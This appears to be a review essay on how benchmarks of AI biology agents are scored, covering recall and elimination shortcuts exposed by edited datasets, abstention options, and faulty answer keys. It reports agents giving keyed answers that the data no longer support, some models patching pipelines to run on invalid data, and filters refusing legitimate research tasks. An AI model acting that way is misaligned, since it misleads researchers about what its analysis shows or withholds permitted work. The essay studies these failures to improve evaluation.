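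Researchers would need to run each version several times. An agent can get different results from the same question on different days, and the MATH comparison shows how easily that variation gets mixed up with the effect of the format. Agreement between two open runs would provide a baseline. If two open runs agree on 80% of the questions, and an open run agrees with a visible-options run on 78%, the format explains very little of the disagreement.

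The distractors should vary too, because their spacing affects how often a near miss matches the key. Testing each question with several sets of options, some closely spaced and others widely spaced, would show whether a result holds for multiple choice in general or only for one writer's distractors.

Reliably detecting a 15-point gap, with marks changing on a quarter of the questions, would take about 85 independent questions. A gap as small as DeepSeek R1's would take about 300, more than BixBench contains. Questions from the same capsule aren't independent, so the actual numbers would be higher, and adding capsules would help more than adding questions to existing ones.

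To test whether the ranking changes, researchers would also need enough agents from different developers, including several of similar ability. They should publish the marks for every question, because similar totals hid many individual changes in both the medical cases and the MATH problems.

Finally, before seeing any results, experts should decide which alternative answers to accept, and apply the same decisions to every version. Suppose a different statistical method gives an overlap of 12.1% for strain 97, and a biologist agrees that the method is reasonable. The open version should then accept 12.1% as well as 10.6%, and the visible version shouldn't offer 12.1% as a distractor.

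## Experiments that test whether a correct answer came from the data

An agent can run sensible code on a dataset and still get its answer from somewhere else. It may already know the answer or rule out the other options from general knowledge, and a benchmark that checks only the final answer still marks it correct. To test for this, researchers remove the data or edit them so that a different answer becomes correct. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) did both. Its agents scored 95% on a set of biology questions but often gave the same answers when the evidence for them was gone.

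### Asking the questions without the data

The simplest check is a *no-data baseline*, in which a model answers the questions without the data files, as in Jin and colleagues' test of BixBench questions. Panigrahi and colleagues ran one with GPT-5 on two sets of multiple-choice questions, their own and those in another benchmark, BAISBench. Both sets are about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. GPT-5 correctly answered 34.7% of Panigrahi and colleagues' questions and 53.4% of BAISBench's.

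Luo, Jia and colleagues (2025) introduced BAISBench in *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery*. They had GPT-4o turn the findings of 41 published studies into 193 questions. Many of those findings agree with textbook biology, so a model can often work out the answer without the data. For example, one question asks for a key characteristic of the immune cells in a newborn's lung. The options are that the cells appeared in only one of two donors, that they were all macrophages, that they were a mixture of T cells, B cells and macrophages, or that they showed no white blood cell markers. A biologist would probably pick the mixture from general knowledge.

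Luo and colleagues report that the best agents did about as well on these questions as graduate-level bioinformaticians. GPT-5's score makes it hard to tell how much of the agents' success came from analysis, although the human participants could also use background knowledge.

To filter out such questions, Panigrahi and colleagues dropped only the multiple-choice ones that both GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet could answer from prior knowledge. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 22% on the remaining questions without an agent's tools. GPT-5 scored higher, perhaps because it is a stronger model and they hadn't used it in the filter.

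Their open questions didn't remove the advantage of prior knowledge either. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 1.90 on the scale from 1 to 5 when it worked alone, and 2.56 inside the Biomni agent. Under its instructions, the judge model gives a 2 to answers that look like general biological knowledge, and higher ratings only to answers that cite numbers or cell groups from the dataset. Without that rule, the model alone might have scored even closer to the agent.

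A *shuffled-data baseline* is similar, but the agent receives a scrambled dataset instead of none. The agent still has a file to load and analyse, so the comparison shows whether the data's content matters. Zhang and Li report that BAISBench includes this comparison and that another benchmark, DiscoveryBench, compares scores with and without data.

Both baselines compare averages, which are easy to misread. An agent can know an answer and also derive it from the data, so if it scores 95% with the data and 83% without them, the data may have decided more than 12% of its answers. To test whether a particular answer depends on the data, researchers have to change the evidence behind it.

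### Removing and reversing the evidence

Zhang and Li argue that no grader can tell from a single run whether a correct answer came from the data. Two agents could write the same code, see the same output and give the same answer, even though only one of them would change its answer if the data changed. A grader that sees only their work on the original data has to give them the same mark.

Zhang and Li therefore made several versions of the data for each question. They first chose a *reference statistic*, a calculation that determines the answer. For example, if a question asks which cell type expresses a gene most strongly, the statistic is the gene's average expression in each cell type. A single statistic could decide only 22 of BAISBench's 193 questions, and for four of those the original data didn't support the benchmark's answer key. Zhang and Li used the other 18 questions, which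 came from 13 studies, in the experiment.

Each question had three edited versions of its data:

- **Evidence intact.** Zhang and Li shuffled the order of the cells and genes and renamed the donors. The answer should stay the same.
- **Evidence removed.** They deleted the gene in question, removed the comparison group or made the candidate groups equal. The data no longer decide the question.
- **Evidence reversed.** They swapped the values of two genes, moved a gene's expression to another cell type or removed many of the cells of one type. The data now support a different option.

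They recalculated the reference statistic on every edited file, including the raw counts, and accepted an edit only if the statistic changed as planned.

Zhang and Li also had to stop agents from discovering the edits. During development, one agent detected a swap from a file name stored in a compressed file's header. After that, they passed every version, including the original, through the same program, which standardised the headers and deleted stored summaries that would have revealed the original values.

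Three Claude models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and two GPT models ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each model ran three times on every version, while Biomni, using Claude Sonnet 5, ran once. The agents had no web access and had to state whether the data supported each answer they gave.

The main measure is *evidence-grounded accuracy*, or EGA. It credits an agent only if its runs on three versions of the data all turn out as they should:

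EGA = Pr[a(E) = c and (a(E_removed) ≠ a(E) or flag(E_removed)) and a(E_reversed) = c′]

Here, a(E) is the agent's answer on the original data, c is the correct option, and c′ is the option that the reversed data support. flag(E_removed) means that the agent said the remaining data couldn't support an answer. The agent must answer correctly on the original data, change its answer or raise the flag when the evidence is removed, and switch to c′ when the evidence is reversed. A stricter version of the measure requires the flag when the evidence is removed.

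### A missing gene and "the only option left"

One question is which gene identified endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. For each gene, the reference statistic is its average expression in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. PECAM1 has the highest value, so the original data support the answer key.

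Zhang and Li removed the evidence by deleting PECAM1 from every part of the file. Claude Opus 5.5 reported that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still chose PECAM1 as "the only option left", and it received full marks under the benchmark's scoring rule.

Swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell reversed the evidence and made PAX7 the correct answer. The table shows the results of all 16 runs on this question.

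| Runs | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (all Claude Haiku 4.5) | Chose PECAM1, but said the data couldn't decide | Chose PAX7 | Derived |
| 2 (both GPT-5.6-Terra) | Chose PECAM1 without that warning | Chose PAX7 | Eliminated |
| 11 (all other runs) | Chose PECAM1 without that warning | Chose PECAM1 | Recalled |

Every run was correct on the original data, so accuracy on this question was 100%. Only Haiku's three runs met all the conditions for EGA, so EGA was 3/16, or 19%.

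In an open-response version of the question, Opus 5.5 couldn't have reached PECAM1 by ruling out the other three genes. But an agent could still write PECAM1 from memory, because it is a well-known marker of endothelial cells.

### How often the answers followed the evidence

Across all 18 questions, the Claude models in Claude Code averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without them, but their EGA was only 41%. The GPT models had similar results.

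| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Credit after removal | Followed reversal | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni with Sonnet 5 | 100% | not tested | 72% | 67% | 39% |

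Random variation doesn't explain these results. When the edits left the evidence intact, the Claude models gave the same answer 98% of the time, which is also how often two runs on the original data agreed.

After Zhang and Li removed the evidence, only 35% of the Claude models' runs included a warning that the data couldn't settle the question. In 84% of those runs, the models still chose the answer marked correct. The agents had to pick an option, and their warnings didn't affect the score. Adding an "insufficient data" option more than halved the credit they received after the evidence was removed.

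After a reversal, the Claude models switched to the new correct option in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%. The scoring rule still used the old key, so it marked agents correct for ignoring the change and incorrect for following it. A judge model that read a shortened record of each run was biased the same way, because it also had the old key. Telling the judge that the agent's own analysis also had to support the answer mostly corrected this.

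Haiku had the lowest accuracy but the highest EGA. Some of its lead came from cases where it changed its answer after the evidence was removed but didn't say that anything was missing. These cases count under the ordinary measure. Under the stricter version, every agent scored between 17% and 28%. Six agents and 18 questions are too few to establish that more accurate agents follow the evidence less.

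### Four routes to a correct answer

Zhang and Li sort the correct runs by what the same agent did when the evidence was removed or reversed. This sorting gives four main routes, plus a remainder of runs in which the agent switched to a third option or gave no answer after the reversal.

| Route | Evidence removed | Evidence reversed | Does it need a closed list of options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived | Changes its answer or flags the gap | Follows the new evidence | No |
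| Eliminated | Keeps the key | Follows the new evidence | Yes, if the agent really did rule out the other options |
| Recalled | Keeps the key | Keeps the key | No |
| Reacts only to removal | Changes its answer or flags the gap | Keeps the key | No |

Fewer than half of the correct runs followed the derived route. About a fifth fitted the elimination pattern, and a similar share fitted the recall pattern.

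These labels describe behaviour, and different ways of thinking can produce the same behaviour. An agent might remember that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells, rely on that memory when the gene is missing, and follow the data when they are available. Its runs would count as elimination even if it never ruled anything out. Combining knowledge with evidence in this way is reasonable, as long as the agent says when it is relying on memory.

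Real elimination can also use the data. If the measurements show that three of the four genes don't mark endothelial cells, the fourth must, but only because the question guarantees that one of the four does. Counting the elimination runs as data use would raise the Claude models' figure from 41% to roughly 60%.

Agents can also eliminate options without using the data. Panigrahi and colleagues read the records of their agents' runs and found that in some runs the agent had used the published literature to rule out options. Open response would prevent both kinds of elimination.

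### Hiding the gene names

An agent might fail to follow reversed evidence because it analyses the data badly or because it relies on prior knowledge over the data. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten of the questions and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, using the same codes in the data, the question, the options and the background text. They left the expression values unchanged, so the data still supported the same answers.

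| Claude models, ten gene questions | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
| Accuracy with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Credit after removal | 79% | 52% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

Without the data, accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It barely changed when the models had the data, so they could do the analysis. They also followed reversed evidence much more often once they couldn't recognise the genes, which is good evidence that prior knowledge had been competing with the data.

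In the original runs, the Claude models followed 62% of reversals on questions they had answered correctly without data and 57% on the others. These figures don't fit so well with prior knowledge being the main obstacle, since the first should then be lower. The two groups of questions differ in other ways, though, so the renaming test is more direct evidence.

Agents could still answer by elimination when codes replaced the gene names. When Zhang and Li deleted the correct gene from the data, agents checked the other three coded genes, found that none fitted and chose the missing one. One agent explained that its answer "was chosen by elimination". These agents couldn't have remembered anything about a gene called G21386, so they must have got the answer from the option list.

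Renaming can also fail to block other kinds of prior knowledge. On one question about the retina, the models still scored 80% without data because they identified the study from its background text and recalled its finding.

### When it is reasonable to distrust the data

A scientist shouldn't accept every surprising measurement. In one reversed dataset, Zhang and Li moved the expression of RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells, to the cone cells. Sonnet 5 found RHO highest in cones but answered rods, on the grounds that the column "looks mis-annotated". EGA counts this as a failure, but a biologist might well have made the same judgement, since a labelling error is more likely than such a basic fact being wrong.

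Two results suggest that reasonable doubt explains only part of the problem. In most runs where agents kept the old key, they never mentioned a conflict between the data and known biology. Agents also followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, in only 67% of runs, slightly above the overall 61%.

The 93% in the renaming test shows that the agents could read the reversed data. But an agent that sees only codes has no reason to find the swapped values suspicious, so the test doesn't show that the agents were wrong to doubt the data when they knew the gene names.

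The agents also stated how well the data supported their chosen option, and these statements showed some doubt that the score does not capture. They claimed full support in only 13% of the runs where they kept the old key, compared with 84% of the runs where they followed the reversal.

The experiment is also small, because Zhang and Li built and checked every edit by hand. Opus 5.5 followed reversed evidence in 59% of runs, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 39% to 80%. All 18 questions come from single-cell biology, and choosing questions that one statistic can decide may have favoured familiar facts. The Claude models answered the six marker-gene questions correctly 96% of the time without data.

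*BioAgent Bench* reports that agents could often complete long bioinformatics pipelines, but tests with corrupted inputs and decoy files showed that individual steps weren't reliable.

### Open numerical problems with invented data

Zhang and Li also tested four problems from GeneBench-Pro, a set of 129 computational biology problems in which an agent must produce its own numbers. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) explains that the benchmark's developers simulate each dataset, so they know the true answer exactly. They set the accepted range so that analyses using different but reasonable methods pass and plausible but wrong analyses fail. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, passed 28.7% of the problems at its highest reasoning level.

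Recall helps much less here because the answers come from simulated datasets, not published findings. On the original data for the four problems, Opus 5.5 passed 42% of its runs, Sonnet 5 passed 17%, and Haiku passed none.

Many of the failed answers still depended on the data. One problem was to estimate how much the strength of a contact between two stretches of DNA differed between patients and healthy controls. Opus 5.5 estimated 1.87, and when Zhang and Li swapped the two groups, its estimate became −1.87. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40. Both estimates fell outside the accepted range, so Opus 5.5 scored zero on both versions, as it would have if it had ignored the swap.

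Zhang and Li therefore measured *transform consistency*, which compares the agent's answer on the edited data with its original answer, adjusted for the edit. If swapping the groups should reverse the sign, an agent that first answered 1.87 should now answer −1.87, even though the true value is −2.40. The Claude models met this standard in 53% of comparisons. Two runs on the same data agreed only 47% of the time, so much of the inconsistency may have been ordinary variation between runs.

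Transform consistency shows that an agent used the data, but not that it used them well. Almost any method that subtracts the controls' average from the patients' average will give an estimate that changes sign when the two groups are swapped. The zero mark was fair as a judgement of the estimate, which was 22% too small.

The agents were also bad at saying when the evidence had been removed. In two of the problems, Zhang and Li scrambled the link between genetic differences and the trait or gene activity they were supposed to affect. The agents fitted a model and reported no effect, but never warned that the data couldn't answer the question. "No effect" may be a fair description of the scrambled data, since an agent that sees no association can't easily tell whether someone has removed one.

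Unlike the BAISBench questions, these problems have no answer options and use invented data. The invented data probably did more to limit recall, since BixBench's questions are also open but still allow recall because their data come from real studies.

### Shortcuts in written solutions

Models can also answer exam problems correctly without doing the intended work. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied how 11 language models solved problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They counted a solution as a shortcut if, at an essential step, the model guessed, searched or relied on memory instead of doing the reasoning the problem was meant to test.

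A panel of judge models labelled 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems as shortcuts, compared with 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists. The 37.4% includes solutions with wrong final answers. Among answers marked correct on the two harder sets, the share of shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

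Humanity's Last Exam has both multiple-choice and short-answer questions, but Ren and colleagues don't report separate rates for the two. They also don't count ruling out listed options as a shortcut. We therefore can't tell from the 37.4% how much the options helped.

Several of the examples don't depend on multiple-choice options. In one, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, checked that the percentage matched and stopped. It never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it hadn't shown that only its answer fitted. An open-response benchmark would still mark the answer correct.

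Whether a method counts as a shortcut depends partly on what the problem is supposed to test. Another model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size from the sixth root of the product and tried nearby primes until a set gave the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because the model skipped the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves that the answer is right, which is enough for a researcher who only needs the six primes.

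The panel's labels also contain errors. On 300 solutions that specialists also reviewed, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts the specialists had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel flagged fewer solutions overall than the specialists did. But with those error rates, the panel would flag too many solutions in any group where fewer than about 30% were shortcuts, so the smaller rates they report may be too high.

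Shortcuts seem more common with some kinds of open answers than others. The panel flagged 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but only 16% on PHYBench, whose physics problems ask for formulas. Ren and colleagues suggest that a whole number or the name of a compound is easier to guess and check than a formula, but present this as a possible pattern, not a proven cause.

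They also tested instructions that banned shortcuts and let models decline to answer. With the strictest version, three models' accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and they declined 22.5% of the time. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the drop in accuracy therefore came from losing correct answers that the panel considered shortcuts.

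Without options, an agent can't choose an answer by elimination, but it can still remember the answer, or guess one and check only that it fits. Testing for recall in an open question requires changing the data. For the strain 97 question, researchers could swap the sample labels of strains 97 and 98. The correct answer would then be the percentage that the original data give for strain 98, which the researchers could calculate in advance. If the two percentages differ clearly, an agent that gets its answer from the data should report the new one, while an agent that remembers the published result would still answer 10.6%.

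## Adding an "insufficient information" option

Sometimes the correct conclusion of an analysis is that the data can't answer the question. If the sequencing files for strain 99 were missing, no method could work out its overlap with strain 97, and a careful biologist would report that. Under forced choice, an agent has to pick a percentage anyway. BixBench's other multiple-choice regime therefore adds a fifth option, "insufficient information", which Weidener and colleagues call "a legitimate conclusion" when the analysis doesn't justify a definite claim.

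However, the BixBench answer key gives a substantive answer to every question, so choosing "insufficient information" never earns a mark. Apart from random variation between runs, adding the option can lower a score but not raise it.

### BixBench with and without the option

| Agent | With the option | Forced choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidener and colleagues' agent | 55.1% | 64.4% | 9.3 points |
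| Claude (early 2025) | 25% | 40% | 15 points |
| GPT-4o (early 2025) | 21% | 33% | 12 points |

The Claude and GPT-4o results come from the original BixBench paper and are too old to be much of a guide to current models. With the "insufficient information" option, both models scored close to the 20% expected from random picking among five choices, but they may not have picked at random. A model that scores 25% may have answered every question and got a quarter right, or answered 30% and got five in six of those right. The second model would be far more useful to a scientist.

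This is why Weidener and colleagues doubt that the regime measures scientific competence. They say it may partly measure risk aversion, since two agents with equally good analyses will score differently if one is more willing to commit to an answer. But they also warn that without the option, agents may guess or fall back on prior knowledge, and some of those answers will earn marks.

In the paper's own version of the test, the mapping model could abstain even when the agent had committed to an answer. In the strain 97 capsule, for example, it abstained when the agent answered 161 instead of 166. Some of the 9.3-point difference may therefore reflect how strictly the mapping model treats near misses.

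Caution has a similar effect when people take tests. In *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, Van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2025) studied 5,914 Dutch medical students who took tests with a "question mark" option and a penalty for wrong answers, as well as adaptive tests without the option. Among students with similar scores on the tests with the option, those who had left more questions unanswered generally did better on the adaptive tests. They probably knew more than they had been willing to answer. The effect was strongest in first-year students and about half as large in fifth-year students.

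*The progress test of medicine* describes a more direct check, in which students who chose the question mark also marked the option they thought most likely. Counting those guesses raised the percentage of correct answers, which suggests that the question mark had hidden some of the students' partial knowledge.

### When it pays to answer

Suppose an agent assigns its answer a probability p of being right. If a right answer earns one mark and both wrong answers and abstentions earn zero, the expected score is p for answering and zero for abstaining, so abstaining can never raise the agent's expected score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves this for any test that marks answers only as right or wrong and gives no credit for "I don't know".

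If each wrong answer costs c marks, the expected mark for answering is:

p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c).

The usual correction for guessing, a penalty of 1/(K − 1), sets the threshold at 1/K. This is the chance that a random guess is right, so random guessing gains nothing on average. The Dutch progress test used this rule. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* reports that the test deducted one mark for a wrong answer on two-option questions and a quarter of a mark on five-option ones.

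This penalty does little to encourage caution. An agent that has ruled out one of four options has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly, so it still gains 1/9 of a mark on average by guessing. Few scientists would report a result with only 33% confidence.

A benchmark that wants answers only above some confidence t needs a penalty of t/(1 − t), which comes from setting the threshold c/(1 + c) equal to t and solving for c:

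| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating the confidence threshold and the penalty in each question's instructions. (It lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Stating them would partly address the worry about risk aversion, because every agent would know how much confidence the test requires. An agent that misjudges its own confidence would still lose marks, but such misjudgment is a weakness in a scientist too.

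### Accuracy, precision and coverage

One number can't show both how often an agent answers and how often its answers are right. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), which describes a literature-search tool for AI agents, therefore reports three:

- **Coverage** is the share of questions that the agent answers.
- **Precision** is the share of those answers that are right.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the agent answers correctly, so abstentions count against it. It equals coverage times precision.

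Weidener and colleagues' 55.1% is an accuracy. The agent got 113 of the 205 questions right, compared with 132 in forced choice. If the mapping model changed its choice only where it had abstained, it must have abstained on at least 19 questions. The same accuracy is consistent with 91% coverage and 61% precision if it abstained on exactly 19 questions, or with 55% coverage and 100% precision if it abstained on all 92 questions it didn't get right.

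The three measures can also disagree about whether a change has improved an agent. On LAB-Bench questions about biological databases, the Librarian tool made GPT-4o more cautious:

| GPT-4o | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 46.7% | 42.8% | 20.0% |
| With the tool | 32.9% | 53.8% | 17.7% |

Accuracy fell slightly, but the number of wrong answers also fell, from about 27 to 15 per 100 questions. GPT-4o would score better with the tool than without it if more than a fifth of a mark were deducted for each wrong answer. The comparison is approximate because the results without the tool cover the full benchmark, while those with it cover only the public part, about 80% of the questions.

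### Questions whose right answer is to abstain

Zhang and Li could test whether agents abstain at the right time because they had versions of each dataset with the deciding evidence removed. They reran the three Claude models with an extra option, "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer". The table shows how often the models chose it and how much credit they received under the original answer key.

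| Version of the data | Chose the new option | Credit without the option | Credit with the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence intact | 0% | 95% | 97% |
| Evidence removed | 57% | 77% | 31% |
| Evidence reversed | 6% | 30% | 21% |

In one case, Zhang and Li deleted the gene TMPRSS2 from the data. Without an "insufficient information" option, Claude Sonnet 5 noticed that the gene was missing but still chose the keyed answer, which it described as "a low-confidence extrapolation". When the option was added, it abstained.

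The "insufficient information" option had much less effect when the evidence was reversed. Reversed evidence still supports an answer, so abstaining would also be a mistake. The agents needed to switch to the answer that the new data supported, and offering another choice didn't make them do that.

The models never abstained when the evidence was intact, so the option did not lower their scores there. It might lower scores on BixBench. Zhang and Li's questions were easy for the Claude models, which had little reason to abstain. An agent that fails half of its questions has more reason to abstain, and on BixBench it would lose any marks it might have gained by guessing.

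When Zhang and Li used intact data, no agent chose the option and accuracy hardly changed, so testing only on intact data would have made the option seem pointless. But on a test with only unanswerable questions, an agent that always abstains would get full marks. Pairing each answerable question with an unanswerable version avoids both problems. On such pairs, an agent that always abstains scores 50%, and one that never abstains scores at most 50%.

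Researchers already build pairs like this in mathematics. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses school problems from which an earlier team had removed one necessary quantity. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which combines 20 datasets, found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. So a model that gets better at solving problems won't necessarily get better at judging when a question can't be answered.

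For the strain 97 question, a benchmark developer could delete the strain 99 samples. A harder version could keep only one sample of each strain. An agent could still calculate a percentage from those files, but it couldn't measure the ordinary variation between samples of the same strain, so it would have no sound basis for deciding which genes had reliably changed.

An "insufficient information" option can't test whether an agent will stop partway through an analysis when it needs to. In *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, Kurjan and Cribbs (2026) report results for 23 models on their benchmark, *FlowBench*. Every model declined to answer questions about finished results when the evidence was insufficient. But when an analysis had an unrepairable fault, such as a truncated file, some models proposed fixes that let the program finish on invalid data. OpenAI's o3 did this in 50%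 of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 never did, and correctly stopped in 75% of cases.

### Safety refusals that look like inability

An agent may also fail to answer because the model, or its provider's filter, treats the question as dangerous. *Same Biology, Different Scores*, which introduces a nine-task biosecurity benchmark called DISSECT, points out that standard multiple-choice benchmarks don't separate these safety refusals from a lack of ability. It also reports that giving a model tools sometimes triggered refusals that disappeared when the tools were removed. An analysis agent could therefore score worse than the same model without tools, even with the same knowledge of biology. The paper calls its findings preliminary.

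Refusals can be common enough to distort a score. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave 61 legitimate research tasks to 16 combinations of model and agent software. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%, and most refusals came from the providers' filters. For example, a filter blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of the tasks, and the model declined another 4%. Many of the tasks used terms from virology or toxicology that may trigger filters, so the rates for ordinary data analysis are probably lower.

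Suppose an agent can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions, but a filter blocks 40% of them regardless of difficulty. Counting blocked questions as wrong gives a score of 36%. Leaving them out gives 60%, and Wintermute and colleagues treat refused runs this way in their pass rates. The first figure measures how useful the agent is with the filter on, and the second is a better estimate of its ability. But the second figure will be too high if the filter mostly blocks hard questions.

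An "insufficient information" option can make a blocked agent look cautious, because it is the natural choice for a mapping model that receives an empty reply or a refusal. In forced choice, the mapping model would have to pick a substantive option, and the blocked agent might get a mark. To prevent this, benchmarks would need to record refusals separately from abstentions before the mapping step.

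### Abstaining in an open answer

In open response, an agent can abstain without a special option. It can write that the strain 99 samples are missing and list the files it checked, which is more useful to a researcher than the letter of an answer choice. It can also give a number with a warning, but then the grader has to decide whether that counts as an answer or an abstention. *AbstentionBench* defines abstention broadly, to include expressing uncertainty or adding caveats.

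Graders usually give abstentions no credit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviewed ten popular benchmarks, and nine of them, including several with open answers, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit. On BixBench, an open answer that abstains scores zero, the same as a wrong percentage, so guessing cannot lower an agent's score.

Models may also answer without enough evidence even when they are allowed to abstain. *EMBL AI Librarian* includes an open-response test of 91 questions about details in biology papers, in which a GPT-5.4 agent could abstain if it lacked evidence. With the Librarian tool, it answered 95.6% of the questions and got 82.6% of those right. Without any search tool, it answered every question and got 17.6% right.

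## Reviews of the questions and answer keys

The main weakness of open response is that an agent can analyse its data soundly and still get no marks, because the answer key is wrong or records only one of several reasonable results. In forced choice, an agent whose number is slightly off can often still pick the right option, but in open response the grader compares that number with the key alone. When experts have reviewed questions that agents failed, they have often blamed the question or the key.

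### Questions that leave the method open

Weidener and colleagues examined a BixBench capsule called Bix-30. It comes from a 2016 study of 175 microRNAs in the blood of patients with myotonic dystrophy, an inherited muscle disease, and of a control group. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, about nine of the 175 would appear to differ by chance alone, so analysts often apply a correction for multiple testing, which demands stronger evidence for each microRNA. The agent tried the capsule's four questions repeatedly:

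| The question asks for | Agent's answers |
|---|---|
| Ratio of the numbers significant under two named corrections | Consistently right |
| Number still significant under all three named corrections | Consistently right |
| Percentage significant before any correction | Mostly wrong |
| Number significant before any correction, after a log transformation and a t-test | Mostly wrong |

For the last two questions, the analyst has to decide how to convert the machine's readings into expression levels, which microRNAs count as detected, how to treat missing values and which version of the t-test to use. For the percentage, she also has to decide what to divide by. If 60 microRNAs are significant, dividing by all 175 gives 34.3%, but dividing by only the 150 that the machine detected gives 40%. With two options for each of these five choices, there could be up to 32 different answers, but the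 key contains only one.

Weidener and colleagues argue that an agent unable to do this analysis would have failed all four questions. They suspect that BixBench partly measures "agreement with implicit analyst conventions".

Another possible explanation is that very few microRNAs remain significant after a strict correction, because the original study found only modest effects, and that this small number is the same under good and bad preprocessing. An agent with poor preprocessing would then also pass the first two questions and fail the last two. Running all the reasonable combinations of choices would help to separate the explanations by showing how many combinations match the answer key.

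The question in another capsule, Bix-60, specifies the calculation clearly but not the inputs. The task is to average "treeness", a quality measure for evolutionary trees, across "all 5 trees", but the capsule contains more than five tree files. Weidener and colleagues list ten of them as examples. Five files can be chosen from those ten in 252 ways, and the question includes no rule for choosing. The agent consistently produced the expected answer anyway, so a faulty question doesn't always lower a score.

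### How far apart human analysts end up

Human experts also get different results from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of football players and referees and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so the lowest estimate implied slightly lower odds of a red card for players with darker skin, and the highest implied almost three times the odds.

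The teams chose 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither their expertise, their prior beliefs, nor their ratings of one another's methods readily explained the spread in their estimates. If a benchmark had used one team's estimate as its answer key, at least some of the other teams would have been marked wrong.

A yes-or-no question would not have removed the disagreement, because twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) tested yes-or-no conclusions directly in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*. They gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions and asked them to test nine hypotheses about whether particular brain regions responded to features of the task. They report that no two teams used identical workflows and that these differences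 substantially affected the conclusions. Answer options help when reasonable methods give similar numbers, but not when those methods lead to opposite conclusions.

Clearer questions might have prevented some of this. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* describes how sociologists reanalyzed the red-card study and found that the teams had interpreted the research question in four different ways. The sociologists attributed the spread of results to the unclear question.

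Other evidence suggests the causes can be harder to find. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, organisers gave 73 teams the same hypothesis and dataset and tried to catalogue every decision each team made. No two teams reached the same set of numbers, and the catalogued decisions explained less than 2.6% of the variation in the numbers.

These research questions were much broader than most BixBench questions, which often specify a threshold or a test. The spread among human teams is therefore a reason to be wary of loosely worded questions, but it doesn't show how many BixBench keys are unfair.

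### Cleaning up BixBench

The best-known review of BixBench comes from Phylo, the company that makes the agent Biomni Lab. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) identifies three reasons why agents failed BixBench questions. Sometimes an agent misunderstood the biology, for example by confusing genes whose activity rose with genes whose activity fell. Sometimes the question was ambiguous, as when it asked about "benign" genetic variants without saying whether to include "likely benign" ones. Sometimes the answer key was wrong. In one case, the reference analysis had given already normalised data to a program that expects raw counts.

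Phylo then worked with domain experts to make BixBench-Verified-50, a set of 50 questions. They removed some faulty questions and reworded others or corrected their keys. They deliberately left unstated some details that they thought a competent expert should be able to fill in. Biomni Lab scored 88.7% on this set, compared with 52.2% on the full benchmark, and the three other agents Phylo tested gained between 23 and 36 points.

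Better wording and corrected keys can't explain the whole rise in scores. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) counts 17 revised questions among the 50, so the revisions could add at most 34 percentage points. Biomni Lab gained 36.5 and Edison Analysis 35.6. Unless the difference is due to chance, the questions that Phylo kept must have been easier for these agents than the ones it left out.

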